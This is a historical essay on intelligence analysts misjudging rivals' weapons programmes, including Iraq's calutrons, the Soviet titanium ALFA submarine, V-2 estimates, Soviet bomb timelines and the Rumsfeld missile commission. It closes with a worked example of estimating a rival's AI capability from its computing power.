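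The Soviet Union had a similar experience. In 1949 its new diffusion plant could enrich uranium only to 40%, so a group of physicists put this material through their experimental electromagnetic equipment. After a month of working round the clock, they had 400 grams enriched to 92 to 98%. Once engineers had fixed the diffusion plant, the government lost interest in the electromagnetic method.

Both countries had found that calutrons cost more than diffusion for a country able to build a diffusion plant, not that they didn't work. Over the following decades, people turned this finding into a more general judgment against calutrons. The United States declassified the technical details between the late 1940s and the mid-1950s. Erkman and colleagues say the main practical reason was that the physics was too widely known to keep secret, but officials also believed that no country would ever make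 weapons material this way. A 1983 review of enrichment methods called the calutron "no longer a viable process".

According to the New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991), American analysts discounted calutrons as a way for Iraq to enrich uranium because Americans had judged them slow and inefficient in the 1940s. Most experts expected Iraq to use centrifuges, which separate uranium gas by spinning it very fast.

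### Why it suited Iraq

In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a reactor that France was building for Iraq. Iraqi officials later told UN inspectors that Iraq had then turned to enriching uranium in secret. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, a July 1992 article by two of those inspectors, Davis and Kay, explains why calutrons were a sensible choice.

Calutrons use enormous amounts of electricity, and Iraq had cheap power, including large hydroelectric plants that stood idle much of the time. Any research laboratory could buy the materials, machine tools, vacuum parts and electronics without facing export controls. The magnets were harder to get because each weighed more than 50 tons. Iraq's state electricity company ordered the iron cores from Europe as rough castings, in a shape that would not arouse suspicion, and Iraqi factories did the final machining. The designers started from data the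 United States had published.

Iraq also considered gaseous diffusion, the method that had made calutrons obsolete in America. It decided against diffusion partly because it did not expect to get the supplies without attracting foreign attention, a risk the Americans of 1945 did not have to consider.

The Iraqis also improved the old design. Their first ion sources, the devices that produce the beam, gave half a milliampere, and the production version was meant to give 150. They added microprocessors, fibre optics and computer-assisted manufacturing, which shortened the pauses between batches and, Davis and Kay report, raised the share of time the machines could run to more than half. Davis and Kay consider the failure to allow for such gains an important part of the misjudgment.

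Iraq's magnets were also better. Erkman and colleagues trace their shape to a design that two Swedish physicists published in 1946, in which the field weakens towards the outside. Unmodified, this design doubles the distance between the beams and increases the blur by only a third, so it separates the isotopes one and a half times as well. It also allows stronger beams. Iraq seems to have compromised in its first-stage machines, giving up some purity for more output. Calutrons had improved in many modest ways since the war, though without a breakthrough, and an analyst who remembered the machines of 1945 would have been unaware of these improvements.

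### How far Iraq had got

Davis and Kay estimate that Iraq's whole nuclear programme, including centrifuges and bomb design, was worth perhaps $5–10 billion between 1981 and 1991 and involved 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. The main calutron plant, at Tarmiya north of Baghdad, accounted for an estimated $2–3 billion, and Iraq was building a copy of it at Ash Sharqat.

When the Gulf War began in January 1991, Tarmiya was still far from working as planned.

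| Tarmiya | Design | January 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage separators | 70 | 8 running, 17 in assembly |
| Ion source current | 150 milliamperes | nearly 100, in one separator |
| Share of time running | 55% | 15–25%, in that separator |
| Product | 15–30 kg a year, more than 90% enriched | about 600 g in total, 4% enriched on average |

The lower end of the design figure is believable. Erkman and colleagues think each separator had four ion sources. Seventy separators would then produce 42 amperes, or an average of 23 if they ran 55% of the time. At about half a kilogram of uranium-235 a year per ampere, 23 amperes would yield 12 or 13 kilograms a year. Erkman and colleagues calculate 14. Davis and Kay thought the full output would be enough for one or two bombs a year.

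The plant's output was tiny by comparison. A separator that produces 100 milliamperes for 15–25% of the time achieves 18–30% of its intended output. If all eight had run that well, Tarmiya would have operated at 2–3.5% of its planned capacity. The 600 grams of product contained about 24 grams of uranium-235.

Iraq had installed about one separator a month since January 1990. At that rate it would have needed another five years to fill the hall, although the 17 in assembly suggest that the pace was picking up. The article's opening summary says that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. That could only have happened if the machines had improved a lot. Davis and Kay say they do not know whether Iraq could have got all 70 working as designed, but the engineering and the staff they interviewed impressed them.

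The sceptics of the 1980s were right that calutrons are slow and troublesome, but wrong to conclude that nobody would use them. Even after the first inspections, some experts found it hard to believe that Iraq had put so much into the method.

### What outsiders could see

Specialists had long said that an industrial calutron plant would be very hard to hide, and Tarmiya had obvious signatures. Its main building measured about 80 by 120 metres, and the site had a 175-megawatt substation. But the main power line ran underground, and the site had no air defences or rows of fences to mark it as important. During the war, American planners listed it as a possible centrifuge plant or missile factory.

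They learned by accident that the site mattered. An American aircraft diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the largest building, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people rushing to remove equipment. Large air raids followed. The first UN inspectors saw that the buildings could not have held centrifuges or missile production. While they were in Iraq, an Iraqi engineer defected and described a huge electromagnetic project. In late June inspectors climbed a water tower at a military compound and saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. They chased and photographed the convoy, which was carrying calutron parts, while Iraqi guards fired at them.

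The analysts who expected centrifuges were right that Iraq was also working on them, but they mistakenly treated the question of Iraq's route as settled once they had a plausible answer. Davis and Kay also suggest that politics may have helped Iraq, because Washington had favoured it in its war with Iran.

Gsponer, a Swiss physicist, disputes that calutrons came as a surprise. In 1979 he was working at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva, when an Iraqi engineer came to ask a colleague for construction details of an unusual magnet. The engineer said he was interested in storing energy, but that would have required a superconducting magnet, and this one was conventional. Gsponer concluded that Iraq wanted to build calutrons. The engineer had come on behalf of Jafar Dhia Jafar, a physicist who had worked at CERN and later led Iraq's nuclear programme. Gsponer argues that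 Western agencies must have known at least as much as he did, and that they may have let the programme grow until they had grounds to use force.

Gsponer's reading of the visit was impressive, and it suggests that Iraq's interest began before the bombing of Osirak. His evidence that governments knew is much weaker. He mentioned Iraq in a draft paper in 1980 but cut the passage before sending the paper to diplomats, partly because he feared for his own safety and his former colleagues'. Iraq did not end up using the CERN design, and Gsponer himself lost confidence in his conclusion. When he heard in 1990 that Iraq might be working on a bomb, he assumed that people would have known if it had got far. One engineer's visit was a reason to keep calutrons on the list of possibilities, but it was not enough to predict that Iraq would build a factory full of them.

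### The titanium submarine

In 1969 people walking along the river Neva in Leningrad noticed a small, modern-looking submarine at the Sudomekh shipyard. The yard had launched diesel submarines before, so Western analysts assumed this was another. Herb Lord, a photo interpreter in US Naval Intelligence, decided it was nuclear-powered. NATO named it the ALFA. It was about 79 metres long, the smallest nuclear attack submarine in the world.

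*Unravelling a Cold War Mystery* (Thamm, 2007) describes the ten-year argument that followed. Thamm took over the case from Lord and wrote the account in 1993 for the CIA's journal, which released it in 2007.

Lord had noticed unusually shiny pieces of hull near the assembly hall. He went back through years of reports and found similar pieces at Severodvinsk, a yard far to the north connected by waterway to Leningrad. He also found changes to the assembly halls, odd railway cars and rising production of titanium sponge, the raw form of the metal. He ruled out aluminium, stainless steel and glass fibre as the hull material. Other steels turn almost black outdoors, which left titanium. A titanium hull would be lighter and stronger than a steel one, so the submarine could dive deeper. It would also be hard to find with magnetic detectors. A 1971 CIA paper supported Lord, concluding that the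 Soviets had spent years learning to shape and weld heavy titanium plates.

American metallurgists objected that nobody could weld a titanium hull in a shipyard. Air ruins a titanium weld, so welders have to shield the metal with a gas such as argon. The experts accepted that the Soviets could weld small aircraft parts in sealed chambers, but not huge sections of hull in a dirty yard. At a CIA meeting in 1978, one expert presented several dozen formulae from published work to prove that titanium alloys dissolve in sea water. A few people suggested that the Soviets had covered ordinary parts in aluminium paint to fool the West.

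The US Navy's submarine builders objected to more than the hull. They were followers of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. Some informants had reported a crew of only 15, and others between 18 and 45, which implied extensive automation. Rickover's team thought it impossible to run a nuclear submarine with so few people and irresponsible to automate its vital controls, so the Navy set the reports aside. There were also signs that the reactor used liquid-metal cooling, which saves space and weight but which the US Navy considered less safe than the water cooling in its own reactors.

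The U.S. Navy's good safety record supported its opinion that liquid-metal reactors were risky, and Soviet experience soon confirmed it. During the first ALFA's sea trials, liquid metal spilled out of the reactor and the Soviets had to tow the submarine away, but they then built more. The American engineers had judged the risk correctly, but they had no evidence that the Soviet Navy would refuse to take it.

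The metallurgists were partly right as well. Nearly every report that mentioned the welding described serious trouble with it, and the first boat took seven or eight years to build instead of the usual one or two. Thamm calls the cost almost prohibitive. The experts had assumed that a shipyard would give up in the face of such problems, but at least six ALFAs were in service by 1985.

### How the analysts won the argument

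Lord argued with the Navy for almost eight years and retired without convincing it. When Thamm took charge in 1978, he decided that photographs would never be enough and asked for more help from human sources. Analysts searched several thousand reports for references to titanium, and photo interpreters trained informants to take more useful pictures.

The CIA then showed the old and new evidence to a second panel of outside experts, and most of them again said that the Soviets probably could not produce titanium hulls in series. This time Naval Intelligence overruled them. Its director sent Thamm to brief the second most senior officer in the Navy, who accepted the assessment and had it distributed. According to Thamm, a letter from the Navy in January 1979 credited the work with saving $325 million on new torpedo designs. That March, American sensors tracked an ALFA under water at more than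 40 knots.

The analysts won without changing the experts' minds. Jones had recommended something similar. He wanted intelligence services to treat their own country's specialists as one source among several, like agents who report on the laws of nature. Their views on what nature allows deserve a lot of weight, but when they contradict the other sources, someone should recheck both, and if the conflict remains, the intelligence staff should decide. With the ALFA, the objection was about shipyards in general, while the evidence from photographs, informants and Soviet industry was about these particular yards.

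A second error made the case harder to win. American analysts stereotyped Soviet submarine designers as cautious people who improved proven technology a little at a time. This stereotype came from the Soviet record, so it was not mirror imaging. The Soviets had kept building submarines with double hulls long after the Americans had moved to single ones, and a system that punished failure gave designers little reason to take risks. A Russian proverb that the better is the enemy of the good enough reportedly hung in the office of the Soviet Navy's commander.

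The two errors supported each other. Anyone who doubted that the Soviets were too cautious to try titanium could be told that metallurgists thought it was impossible, and anyone who doubted the metallurgists could be told about Soviet caution. But each error took different evidence to refute. Thamm had to show that Soviet welders could handle thick titanium plate, which would answer the metallurgists, and also that an admiral had chosen to build a whole class of submarines from it, which the welding evidence could not prove.

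### Imagining the V-2 as a solid-fuel rocket

British specialists made a similar mistake in 1943, when photographs of the German test station at Peenemünde showed what looked like large rockets. Jones recalls that experts put the weight at 80 tons. The only practical rockets they knew burned cordite, a solid explosive, inside a steel case. The whole case had to withstand the pressure of the burning gas, so steel made up about half the rocket's weight. An 80-ton missile would make sense only with a warhead of about ten tons, and the government began to prepare for a warhead of that size. The real V-2 burned alcohol with liquid oxygen, weighed about 12 or 13 tons, and carried a warhead of about one ton.

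*The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter in a British history of the country's wartime air defence, confirms the outline. It gives estimates of 60 to 100 tons for the rocket in June 1943 and attributes them to ignorance of the fuel. A British paper from that April had apparently assumed a solid fuel without saying so. The assumption led some people to expect a terrible weapon, but it led Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, to think that such an unwieldy rocket was probably a hoax.

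Liquid-fuel rockets were public knowledge. The American Robert Goddard had launched one in 1926 and published a paper on the subject in 1936. Even in the German Army, the head of ballistics reported in January 1932 that black powder was still the only practical fuel, and a junior officer, Walter Dornberger, had to persuade him to let the work on liquids continue. The British experts of 1943 held an opinion that German experts had given up about ten years earlier.

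In June 1944 a test rocket crashed in Sweden. Officers who examined the wreckage reported a pump that seemed to use the fuel as a lubricant, which reminded Jones's staff of a textbook process for liquefying gases. They concluded that one of the rocket's propellants was liquid oxygen, and searched hundreds of reports from agents and prisoners for mentions of it. Only five reports mentioned it, and all five described a light rocket.

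Goodchild (2013), in *R. V. Jones and the Birth of Scientific Intelligence*, warns that the history of this work has relied almost entirely on Jones's memories, and Jones is the one who was right in this story. He is not the only source for the solid-fuel assumption, but that assumption was only part of the problem. Walker (1967), in *The Mare's Nest by David Irving*, a review of a book on the German weapons, mostly blames poor organisation and Cherwell's jealousy of the minister in charge of the investigation.

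### The dismissals nobody remembers

All these stories are famous because the sceptics were wrong. They show that experts can mistake their own side's failure for a general limit, and how this happens, but not how often. Calculating the error rate would require counting all dismissals, both correct and mistaken.

Suppose experts reject 100 reports of unfamiliar foreign methods, and four of the methods turn out to be real. The experts were right 96% of the time. If they had rejected only eight reports and been wrong about four, they would have been right only half the time. Historians would know of the same four mistakes in either case, because when experts correctly dismiss a method, there is no factory for inspectors to find and nobody sets up an inquiry.

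Iraq, for example, looked into gaseous diffusion, chemical enrichment and lasers as well as calutrons and centrifuges. An analyst in the 1980s who predicted that Iraq would not build a diffusion plant would have been right. Davis and Kay devote one sentence of their article to Iraq's decision on diffusion.

Jones was aware of this. He wrote that the experts alone had sometimes been right, and that his staff had many successes in dispelling scares by preferring the simpler explanation. He described several of the experts' mistakes in detail but none of those successes.

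Some of the listed failures may not have been failures, including Clark's example of the Soviet antiship missile. In *Another View of S&T Analysis*, a reply to Clark, Brown objected that the missiles were not a serious threat in the early 1960s. A missile needs a ship or aircraft to carry it within range and some means of finding the target, and the Soviets built up most of that later. If Brown is right, the early sceptics judged the situation correctly at the time and seem wrong only because it changed.

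Analysts who trusted experts less would catch more programmes like Iraq's calutrons, but they would also believe in more programmes that did not exist, as most American agencies did in 2002 when they took Iraq's aluminium tubes for centrifuge parts. These cases therefore do not show that such analysts would do better. Jones made a smaller mistake of this kind over the V-1 flying bomb. Each launch site had a fuel store divided in two, which suggested two chemicals that had to be kept apart. The Germans were already using such a pair, hydrogen peroxide and a permanganate, so his staff concluded that a rocket motor burning them drove the bomb. They were especially pleased with the idea because Britain had never used those fuels. But the chemicals powered only the launching catapult, and the bomb itself ran on low-grade petrol.

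## Assuming the rival needs the same inputs, standards and time

An analyst who accepts that a rival can build a weapon still has to estimate when it will be ready. The most convenient guide is the home country's own record of how many factories, tests and years its programme took. Assuming that any other country would need the same is another form of mirror imaging. It can mislead even an analyst who is right about the rival's technical route, because the rival may obtain the same inputs differently, skip some of them, or accept a standard that the home country would reject.

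### What Groves heard from the companies

At the end of the Second World War, General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American atomic bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, predicted that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb, but it needed only four. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, uses government records to show why Groves was confident in his estimate.

On 21 May 1945 Groves telephoned G. W. Read, a senior official at DuPont, the chemical company that had built the Hanford plutonium plant in Washington State. Groves asked how long the Soviets would take to build a similar plant. DuPont had once built an ammonia plant in Moscow, and Read remembered Soviet mechanics so poor that they "allowed machinery to pound itself to death". Even with the American blueprints, he said, the Soviets would not "live long enough to build one of these things".

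On 1 June four company executives spoke to the Interim Committee, a group of officials and scientists planning postwar nuclear policy. The executives based their judgments on the plants they knew.

| Executive | Type of plant | Time the Soviets would need |
|---|---|---|
| Walter Carpenter, DuPont | Plutonium | At least 4–5 years, if they had the basic plans |
| George Bucher, Westinghouse | Electromagnetic separation | 9 months for a pilot plant with German help, at least 3 years for full operation |
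| James Rafferty, Union Carbide | Gaseous diffusion | At least 10 years without American knowledge |
| James White, Tennessee Eastman | His company's plant in Tennessee | No figure, but he doubted they could make the equipment precisely enough |

Carpenter said DuPont had relied on 10,000 to 15,000 other companies to finish Hanford on time. White listed the special ceramics, vacuum tubes and stainless steels his plant had needed. Rafferty said the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge used more than five million porous barriers, and he thought the Soviets would need five years just to develop the barrier.

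None of these figures is close to 20 years, and Carpenter's was nearly right. The Soviets tested their first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and three months after he spoke. They made its plutonium in a graphite reactor near Chelyabinsk in the Urals, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. Rafferty was too pessimistic about the Soviets. *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia* (Podvig 2011) dates their first diffusion plant to November 1949 and the first one to produce weapons-grade uranium to 1952 or 1953.

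In June 1948, Groves still argued in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviets could not build a bomb in under ten years, even if the United States had sent them complete blueprints on the day of victory over Japan. The diffusion plant at Oak Ridge alone had required 12,000 construction drawings, and he wrote that these and the plans for the rest of Oak Ridge would weigh more than 230 tons.

Those documents all described ways of enriching uranium. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so the Soviets did not have to finish enrichment plants like those at Oak Ridge before building it. The United States had paid for several methods at once because it was in a hurry and could not be sure which would work. Groves treated the cost of that whole wartime effort as the minimum cost of a bomb.

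Houghton calls the mistake "a classic case of mirror-imaging". That is true of the drawings and the 10,000 suppliers, but Read's opinion of Soviet mechanics is closer to a stereotype. Groves lengthened his estimate by assuming both that the Soviets would need everything the Americans had needed and that they would be much worse at providing it.

### The official forecasts

The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates was responsible for producing the US government's agreed forecast. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) follows the office's forecasts from 1946 until the first Soviet atomic test.

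| Date of forecast | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most likely date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 | None given |
| December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The analysts issued their last forecast five days before the explosion. Over three years, their estimates had become more precise but less accurate.

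In 1946, American analysts said they were relying on current Soviet science and industry, the past performance of Soviet and German scientists, and "our own past experience". Their June 1947 forecast shows how they used the American record. They believed that the Soviets had, at best, a small experimental reactor like the one the Americans had first run in December 1942. The United States tested its first bomb 31 months later, in July 1945. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, the same date the analysts called "the absolute lower limit" for a Soviet bomb.

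Applying the American timetable to the Soviet programme is mirror imaging in its simplest form, and the resulting estimate was off by only four or five months. Steury concludes that American experience did not provide a valid timetable for the Soviet programme. But the same analysts did far worse when they added time for shortages they thought the Soviets faced. That added time accounts for most of the gap between the estimates of January 1950 and mid-1953.

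### Uranium, calcium and spies

Analysts believed the Soviets' main shortage was uranium. The United States controlled nearly all the world's richest ore, which was at least half uranium, while the Soviets often had to use ore containing only 1 or 2%. Washington and London had bought up foreign supplies and restricted exports of equipment. The analysts took their figures for Soviet reserves from prewar geological surveys and had no direct evidence of the deposits in the Urals that the Soviets were mining by 1946.

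They did have evidence that the Soviets were processing a lot of uranium. In December 1946 an engineer reported that a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was making 500 kilograms of very pure calcium a day and sending it to the Soviet Union. By January the works was shipping 30 tons a month, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Pure calcium can extract uranium metal from ore, a step for which American plants used magnesium. Steury says that so much calcium could only have been for nuclear use. Shipping papers later showed that three railway cars of it went to a Soviet uranium factory near Moscow.

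Analysts calculated from these shipments that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, and inferred that two plutonium reactors were under construction. They then decided that this could not be right, because they estimated that the Soviets had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves, which would last less than four years at that rate. They kept their reserve estimate and concluded that the programme was going badly.

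The Bitterfeld calcium was also an input, and it pointed to the right answer. Someone had observed the Soviets using it, whereas the analysts had inferred the ore shortage from old surveys. Willard Machle, who ran scientific intelligence at the CIA, complained after the Soviet test that the agency had based its estimates of uranium "entirely on geologic reasoning". British intelligence, which forecast a bomb by January 1951, relied largely on the same argument about ore.

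The Soviets also benefited from espionage by Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who passed them details of the American plutonium bomb. In July 1950, the Office of Reports and Estimates still did not believe that the Soviets had gained anything from spying on the Manhattan Project. Steury adds that the Soviets had captured or recruited German scientists, could read what the Americans had published about the project, and knew for certain that a bomb would work. They could also force people to work, which DuPont could not. Bukharin, in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, reports that more than 20,000 prisoners were working in late 1947 at Ozersk, the closed city around the plutonium plant.

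Nobody can reliably say how much time each of these advantages saved. Groves misjudged what Soviet industry could do with information, and espionage cannot explain that mistake. He had thought the Soviets would need over ten years even if they were given the complete blueprints, which is more than any spy delivered.

Some of the failure had nothing to do with how analysts reasoned about the Soviets. Soviet security had cut off nearly all scientific news by March 1948. The office wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, but none dealt solely with the Soviet bomb, because Berlin and other crises took up its time. Steury also suggests that its analysts, many of them scientists from the Manhattan Project, were used to hard data and may not have known how to use informants' reports.

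### Judging enrichment by electricity

After 1949 American analysts needed to know how many bombs the Soviets could make, which depended partly on how much uranium they were enriching. Nobody could see inside the plants. But gaseous diffusion uses enormous amounts of electricity, and power lines and generating stations are hard to hide. Specialists measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which count the effort needed to separate the isotopes. An analyst could therefore estimate a plant's yearly output from

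output in SWU = electricity used ÷ electricity needed per SWU

The CIA put a lot of work into estimating how much power the Soviet atomic plants were getting. Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* describes how a colleague found a photograph of the Urals power grid's control room in a Soviet magazine in 1958. The colleague had once run Boston's electricity supply from a similar room, experience that helped in understanding the Soviet system. The picture helped the agency work out the plants' power supply.

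In *Mission to Birch Woods*, an account of American spy flights over Soviet diffusion plants, Lowenhaupt admits that he had expected one good photograph to reveal a plant's power consumption and layout. Interpreting such pictures took months, because the Soviets had not been able to copy American plants and had designed their own. Bukharin reports that by 1965 US intelligence had reasonably accurate figures for the power going into the plants but was very uncertain about their efficiency, and therefore their output.

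By then the Soviets had also begun to use centrifuges, which needed far less power. The Manhattan Project had dropped centrifuges because they kept breaking down, but German, Austrian and Soviet engineers working in the Soviet Union developed a short, simple and reliable one. A trial plant with about 2,400 of these machines started operating at Novouralsk, in the Urals, in 1957.

Historians disagree about when the Soviet Union's first large centrifuge plant opened. Bukharin says it started up in three phases from 1962 to 1964, while Podvig dates those phases from 1964 to 1966. Both describe a slow changeover from diffusion to centrifuges after that, and the last diffusion machines did not shut down until the early 1990s.

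Bukharin (2004), in *Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex*, estimates that the whole changeover cut electricity use to about a tenth while enrichment capacity doubled or tripled. Each unit of enrichment therefore took 20 to 30 times less electricity than before.

American officials knew a good deal about the centrifuge. According to the National Security Archive (2012), a research group that publishes declassified documents, the US Atomic Energy Commission brought Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on the Soviet centrifuge, to Washington in early 1957. Zippe then rebuilt the machine at the University of Virginia. In 1960 Union Carbide reported to the Commission that a small secret centrifuge plant would need about four megawatts of power, while a diffusion plant would need hundreds or thousands. That comparison overstates the difference in power use if the diffusion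 plant is also much larger, but officials understood that a centrifuge plant could escape notice.

In July 1964, US agencies judged that the Soviets were probably not producing significant amounts of enriched uranium with centrifuges, because their diffusion plants were so large that another method seemed largely unnecessary.

How wrong the agencies were depends on the disputed dates of the new centrifuge plant. By Podvig's figures, the Soviet diffusion plants had a capacity of at least 4.4 million SWU a year by 1964, and the centrifuge plant had 0.72 million when complete. If the plant was complete in 1964, centrifuges provided at most about a seventh of the total. If its first phase was only just starting, the agencies were nearly right about the situation at the time but failed to foresee what was coming.

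The error would have grown quickly for anyone who kept judging output by electricity use. Podvig estimates that in 1971 Novouralsk had 4.88 million SWU a year of centrifuge capacity and 1.3 million of diffusion capacity. If the centrifuges needed a twentieth to a thirtieth as much power per unit, they would have drawn only as much power as 0.16 to 0.24 million SWU of diffusion capacity. An analyst who knew the plant's exact power supply and assumed it all went to diffusion would have estimated about 1.5 million SWU a year, about a quarter of the 6.2 million that Podvig's figures imply.

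Soviet buildings revealed little about the centrifuges inside, because the Soviets put the first ones in a diffusion building and later stacked them in layers in the halls of old diffusion plants. They also kept quiet on purpose. When Zippe patented the design in the West, Soviet officials decided not to object because a protest would have shown that they were using the design, according to their chief centrifuge designer of the 1950s.

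This is weaker evidence of mirror imaging than Groves's forecast. The agencies admitted that they did not know how efficient the Soviet plants were, and Bukharin does not say that they used American figures instead. Their 1964 judgment started from what the Soviets had built. The case does show that a well-measured input can become a poor guide to output when the rival changes its method, which also matters when judging AI developers by their compute. This kind of analysis would have worked much better on Iraq's calutrons, which used a lot of electricity.

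### The Rumsfeld Commission's five years

By the 1990s the question was how soon countries such as North Korea, Iran and Iraq could build an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which has a range of more than 5,500 kilometres. Congress set up the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, chaired by Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary. Its nine members reported in July 1998 and argued in their *Executive Summary* that American and Soviet history was no longer a useful guide.

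The superpowers had wanted large numbers of accurate, safe and reliable missiles, but a country that wanted to deter or frighten the United States could manage with a few poor ones. It could use designs that American engineers had rejected and skip much of the testing. It could also hide much of the work and get technology and experts from abroad. The Commission pointed to Russian and Chinese help for Iran.

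The Commission concluded that a country with a well-developed industry based on the Scud, a Soviet short-range missile descended from the German V-2, could fly a long-range missile within about five years of deciding to build one. It estimated ten years for Iraq. It also warned that the United States might not know about the decision for several of those years.

The Commission's best example was the No Dong, a North Korean missile with a range of 1,300 kilometres. American agencies expected North Korea to test the missile many times before deploying it, because the United States and Russia had always done so with theirs. North Korea deployed it after what the Commission believed was a single successful flight, and the US government took a long time to recognise the deployment. The analysts had wrongly treated a superpower's standard of reliability as a requirement for every country.

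In a March 1999 letter, the Rumsfeld Commission (1999) also criticised how analysts worked. It had found many unwilling to estimate anything beyond their hard evidence, so they never tested other explanations of what a country might be doing. It wanted them to compare the new missile states with one another and to study inputs, such as the foreign technology and experts a programme was obtaining.

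### The CIA's reply and the launch of August 1998

The CIA disagreed about the timetable. In a March 1998 report, it had said that North Korea might within a few years deploy a missile able to reach parts of Alaska and Hawaii. According to the Arms Control Association, the agency thought no other new missile state was likely to develop, produce and deploy an ICBM that could hit the United States in the next decade, even with foreign help. It also thought a country was unlikely to buy one sooner.

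Robert Walpole, the senior intelligence officer for missiles, denied that the agencies were using an American template. "We frequently caution ourselves against any mirror-imaging," he told an audience in Washington (*North Korea's Taepo Dong Launch and Some Implications*, 1998). He said the United States, the Soviet Union and China had all built their ICBMs differently, so analysts had to judge each country separately.

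He thought the Commission's five-year rule was too general for the same reason. Iran's Shahab 3 was based on the No Dong and Iran had foreign help, yet its first test came several years after North Korea's. At a similar pace, Iran would need many years to build a missile that could reach the United States. The Commission had asked for this sort of comparison between new missile states, and this one suggested a slower timetable.

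In *The Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States*, Walpole (2000) told the Senate that the Commission had looked only at what a country could do, while earlier intelligence reports had focused on what it was most likely to do.

American military leaders sided with the CIA. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Missile Controversies* (1999) reprints a letter of 24 August 1998 in which General Hugh Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the Commission's scenario of fast, undetected development "unlikely". A month later, Rumsfeld told senators that such development was already happening and that no country was going to do what the United States had done.

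A week after Shelton's letter, on 31 August, North Korea launched a Taepo Dong-1 rocket to try to put a satellite into orbit. The CIA had expected two stages, but the rocket had three. The third stage failed, but the launch convinced many people in Washington that the Commission had been right.

The technical record was more mixed. Walpole said outside experts who had seen the agencies' intelligence had not predicted the third stage either. North Korea had tested some important parts of an ICBM about when the CIA expected, though with a different rocket. The agency had also been too pessimistic about the Taepo Dong missiles, expecting flights to begin years earlier than they did. Walpole believed North Korea had decided to build an ICBM about ten years before the launch. If so, it had already taken twice as long as the Commission's rule allowed.

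### What happened to the forecast

The CIA accepted part of the criticism. In its 1999 estimate, it began counting a missile as a threat from its first successful flight test instead of waiting for traditional deployment. Walpole explained that a country might think one or two missiles were enough and test only once. He acknowledged that the new definition made threats appear a few years earlier.

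Greg Thielmann, who had directed the State Department's intelligence office for missiles and weapons proliferation, thought that the agencies had given in to political pressure. In *Rumsfeld Reprise?* (2003), he objected that the new estimate emphasized what "could" happen over what was likely. On the Commission's fifth anniversary, he checked its forecast. None of the new missile states had tested an ICBM, or any missile with a range of even 3,000 kilometres, and North Korea's larger rocket, the Taepo Dong-2, had not flown.

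Politics explains some of that delay, because North Korea announced in September 1999 that it would pause long-range tests. It launched the Taepo Dong-2 in July 2006, but the rocket failed within a minute. North Korea first tested an ICBM, the Hwasong-14, on 4 July 2017, nineteen years after the Commission reported. Even the Lexington Institute's *Intelligence Leak Confirms Missile Threat Commission's Predictions*, which defends the Commission, concedes that the threats took more than 15 years to mature.

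The Commission said that a country could fly a missile within about five years of deciding to do so, not that one would fly by 2003. Outsiders did not know when a country had decided, so the forecast is very hard to disprove. Its defenders can always say that the decision came later. But the Commission also wrote that North Korea and Iran were "even now pursuing" the ability to threaten American territory, which gave readers good reason to think that the five years had begun. Thielmann concludes that the Commission was wrong about what these countries intended, how fast they could work, or both.

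The criticism of the agencies was sounder than the forecast. North Korea did deploy a missile without the tests American analysts expected, and the CIA changed its definition of a threat partly for that reason. But a country that lowers its standards can skip only the work those standards require. Even an inaccurate ICBM needs stages that separate in flight and a warhead that survives the heat of re-entry. Thielmann lists both among the hurdles the Commission passed over too quickly, and notes that most possible suppliers had promised not to help.

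The five-year rule was therefore an overcorrection. The No Dong was good evidence that North Korea would accept a barely tested medium-range missile, but it was little help in estimating how long its engineers would need to solve the problems of a missile with more than four times the range.

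## Measuring a rival's AI by its computing power

An analyst who knew how much electricity the Soviet plant at Novouralsk received in 1971 could still have missed three-quarters of its output, because centrifuges, which use much less electricity than the older method, were doing most of the enrichment. Similarly, outsiders can roughly count a rival's AI chips, but estimating its AI from that count also requires numbers that depend on how the developer works.

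### From chips to capability

The compute that goes into training one model is

chips owned × share used × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can perform each second under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chip reaches in practice. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another.

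Suppose a rival owns 100,000 chips and puts all of them on one training run. Each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is about the speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. They reach 40% of that speed and run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations

Compute measures only the amount of arithmetic. To compare developers whose methods differ, an analyst multiplies that amount by algorithmic efficiency relative to some base year, which gives effective compute. Finally, the analyst estimates capability from effective compute, based on how the two have been related in the past.

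Errors at each step multiply. In this invented case, the analyst makes three modest mistakes about the hardware and a larger one about methods:

| | Analyst's figure | True figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips on the run | 100,000 | 120,000 | 1.2 times |
| Utilisation | 40% | 50% | 1.25 times |
| Length of the run | 100 days | 120 days | 1.2 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 | 2 | 2 times |
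| Effective compute | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 12.4 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 times |

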